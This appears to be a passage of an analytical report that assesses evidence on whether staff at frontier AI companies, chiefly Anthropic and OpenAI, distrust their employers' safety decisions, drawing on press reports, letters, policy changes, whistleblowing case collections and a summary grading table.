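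The sources disagreed about what to do. Some thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted companies to stop training new models. Another proposal was to keep the newest models inside the companies, which would make employees more important as a check.

Some of Mills' sources distrusted their leaders as well as the models. Researchers and employees feared that executives would choose profits over safety, and several employees felt that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. This distrust is different from doubt about a model, because a researcher may think a model is too dangerous to release and still fully expect the chief executive to hold it back.

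Mills doesn't say how many sources worked at each company, and some worked at neither. Even 25 Anthropic employees would be only about 0.5% of that company's staff. The claim about "many employees" therefore depends on what the sources said about their colleagues. People involved in a debate may judge their colleagues' views fairly well, but they will know their own teams best.

A July 2026 letter is better evidence of how common the worry is. More than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies, including senior researchers at OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, called for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development, according to Fortune (2026). The signers were a minority of staff, since Anthropic alone has more than 5,000 employees. An employee could also sign such a letter while trusting her own company, particularly if she thought it could not realistically slow down alone.

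In the replies to Axios that Mills quotes, neither company denied that staff had these doubts. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic agreed that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe", and said it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company. It had already delayed the start of training for a recent model to improve security.

Six days later, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The company had sold shares to the public less than two weeks earlier, so the pause could be expensive. It gives an employee who had expected Anthropic's executives to choose profits some reason to reconsider.

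Staff pressure may not have caused the pause. In September Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's alignment lead, had warned that development was becoming too fast to keep safe, quoting an essay by Dario Amodei, the chief executive. Amodei and his worried staff may have agreed on much of this before Axios reported anything. The pause also covers only general release, so it does not address the objections of employees who are more worried about internal use or want training to stop.

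### Growth and disagreement at Anthropic

Nolan (2026) writes in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that Anthropic has at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it has grown. Most of its early employees came from the AI safety community, and many from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to use evidence and reason to do the most good.

A company's culture can change without anyone changing their mind. Suppose 80% of a company's first 500 employees joined mainly because of safety, but only 20% of the next 4,500 did. The share among all 5,000 would be 26%. The company might still make better safety decisions than before, because a security engineer who joined for the salary can be very good at security. But an executive who cut a safety test would probably face less resistance.

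Nolan's account of the culture relies on three former employees and two people familiar with the company, a small sample for a company of 5,000. The former employees may also have left before recent changes. The harshest comment in the article came from Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, who said many researchers he knew thought Anthropic was the company most likely "to get everyone killed". This shows how bitterly some people in AI safety now regard Anthropic, but it is weak evidence of what its own staff think. Anthropic told Fortune that it remained true to its vision of putting safety at the centre of its work.

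Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, spends up to 40% of his time on company culture and credits constant communication with keeping employees aligned, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez in *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei is steering a possible $2 trillion IPO*. Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026), which summarises a Washington Post article, describes his essays, long internal memos and twice-monthly talks to all staff.

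Employees who know their leader's reasoning in this much detail can notice when a decision contradicts it. They may also absorb his assumptions, in which case their agreement would be poor evidence that he is right. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, an outsider who often criticises the company, called its safety culture relatively strong but still inadequate.

### How staff received the February 2026 policy change

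Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy tested employees' trust in the company's promises. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the new version dropped many earlier commitments, including one not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous.

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports that Anthropic defended the new policy with its usual argument that a careful company should not fall behind less careful ones. Anthropic also argued that the old policy gave it a reason not to admit that a model had reached a dangerous threshold, because the admission could trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause.

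There is very little evidence of how employees reacted to version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Holden Karnofsky, who led work on it at Anthropic, defended it in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He expected "some people" to be upset by the move away from hard commitments, but did not say whether he meant staff. He also pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy.

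A commenter on another copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled that in almost every conversation they had had on the subject, Anthropic employees had called the old policy an explicit commitment and urged the commenter to hold the company to it. If this memory is accurate, some employees had vouched for a promise that their company later withdrew. But the memory doesn't show what those employees thought in February 2026. They may have felt betrayed, or Karnofsky's arguments may have persuaded them.

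The change could make it easier for an employee who tests models to report an alarming result, because the result is less likely to stop the whole company's work. But if her managers decide to continue, she can no longer point to a promise that they would stop, so her complaint may count only as an objection and not as a report of a breach.

### Signs that staff are heard

OpenAI's researchers have sometimes changed their leaders' minds. Lovely's *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down* (2026) uses internal Slack messages to describe one such case. International Business Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Facing Pressure From Within* (2026), published the same day, reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had abandoned plans for a further $25 million of political spending, and cited this as an example of researchers' influence. However, this decision was not about whether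 to release a model.

Fried, Mills and Curi (2026) argued in *AI's rebellion phase* that any deal AI companies strike with the US government or each other will also have to satisfy their top scientists. These scientists are in an unusually strong position. According to International Business Times, some of the most sought-after have received pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and researchers can also get favourable vesting terms and considerable freedom to speak publicly.

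Hubinger's case is also encouraging. In September he publicly agreed with Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic with a warning about AI, and in late November Mills still described Hubinger as the company's alignment lead. But Amodei had voiced similar worries, so Hubinger was not really defying him. An employee who accused Amodei of breaking a promise might fare worse.

Less powerful workers seem to have less influence. AIWI's *What Happens When AI Insiders Speak Up?* describes a case from September 2025 in which more than 30 current and former workers who labelled data for xAI said its Grok model had produced child sexual abuse material. According to AIWI, xAI's safety team had raised concerns internally and nobody had acted on them. AIWI did not contact the companies in its case studies, so this account lacks xAI's side.

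These sources rarely include employees who simply trust their company's decisions. The largest show of support for a leader is still the 2023 letter in which more than 700 OpenAI employees backed Sam Altman, and they had reasons besides trust to sign it.

### Earlier interviews with responsible-AI staff

Academic researchers have described their methods more fully, but they conducted most of their interviews before companies had today's safety frameworks. Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 practitioners at 19 organisations for *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (2021). The practitioners commonly said that their companies acted on ethical problems only under outside pressure, such as bad publicity, and did not reward people for preventing harm.

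In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues studied technology workers whose job was to bring ethics into product development. They found a gap between companies' stated policies and their practice. Product launches took priority, and ethical improvements were hard to express in the metrics companies used to judge success. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the relationships these workers relied on. Employees who raised a problem therefore took a personal risk, especially if they came from a marginalised group.

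The same year, Widder, Zhen and colleagues published *It's About Power*, based on a survey of 115 people and 21 interviews with software engineers and others in the industry. What people felt able to do about an ethical concern depended partly on whether they could afford to lose their job and whether their immigration status was secure.

These studies are good evidence that the obstacles existed, but their samples were too small and selective to show how common the obstacles were. The participants also mostly dealt with problems such as bias and privacy, and many worked for companies that did not build frontier models. Some of the obstacles clearly remain. For example, OpenAI's safety staff were reorganised and several senior members left in the summer of 2026.

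### Who talks to reporters

Contented employees seldom contact journalists. Suppose a company has 5,000 employees, and 500 of them distrust its safety decisions. If 20 of those 500 and five of the others talk to a reporter, 80% of the reporter's sources will be critics, although only 10% of the staff distrust the decisions. At another company of the same size, 2,500 employees might distrust the decisions but be more afraid to talk, so the reporter might again hear from 20 critics and five supporters. The reporter couldn't tell the two companies apart by counting sources.

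Lists of cases have a similar bias. AIWI reviewed more than 70 whistleblowing cases and published 22, of which 16 were anonymous. It summarised five of the 16 as a sample and concluded that internal channels were missing, inadequate or part of the problem in each. But all five had reached the press, and employees have little reason to contact a reporter if their manager fixes the problem.

This bias matters much less if a source describes a specific event. In another of AIWI's cases, from April 2025, insiders said OpenAI had cut safety testing of its flagship models from months to days and had run the tests on earlier versions than the ones it released. One employee with the test records could show whether this was true, even if all her colleagues were happy.

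Equity can discourage employees from criticising their employer. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI, he refused to sign its non-disparagement agreement, even though refusing put at risk about $2 million of equity, or 85% of his family's net worth. Most people would probably have signed. Coxon left Anthropic after four months, and employees there must stay six months before any of their stock vests, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026). Axios contrasts him with researchers who resigned over safety after years of work and who presumably owned their shares by then. Public criticism may therefore come mostly from people who have little equity to lose or already own theirs, while those waiting for a large block to vest stay quiet.

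Coxon also still had equity in OpenAI, an earlier employer and a competitor of the company he had left. However, his warning was about AI developers in general and could have hurt both companies.

Anthropic's sale of shares made employees' financial incentives a bigger concern. Fore writes in *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* that Amodei has reportedly worried that AI workers are putting money ahead of the mission, and that the company asks job candidates what they would do if its stock fell to zero. Candidates can easily guess which answer the company wants. Employees with valuable shares may also come to sincerely believe that their company is careful, so those who stay silent aren't necessarily hiding doubts.

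The table grades the evidence separately on whether some employees fit each description and on whether many do.

| Employees who... | Main evidence | Evidence that there are some | Evidence that there are many |
|---|---|---|---|
| don't know or trust their speak-up channel | AIWI's interviews | Fair | Weak |
| doubt that the newest models are safe to release | Mills' sources | Strong | Fair, with some support from the July letter |
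| fear that executives will put profits first | Mills' sources | Strong | Weak |
| think Anthropic's safety culture has suffered from growth | Nolan's five sources | Fair | Weak |
| feel let down by Anthropic's February 2026 policy change | One commenter's memory of earlier conversations | Weak | None |
| can change a leader's mind | Lovely, and Fried and colleagues | Strong for top researchers | Weak |

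Most of this evidence concerns OpenAI and Anthropic. Google DeepMind's staff have spoken publicly mainly about military contracts, and much less is known about what employees at Meta or Mistral think. Of AIWI's 16 anonymous cases, six involve OpenAI and five involve xAI. Those two companies may have more unhappy employees than their competitors, but they may also attract more reporters.
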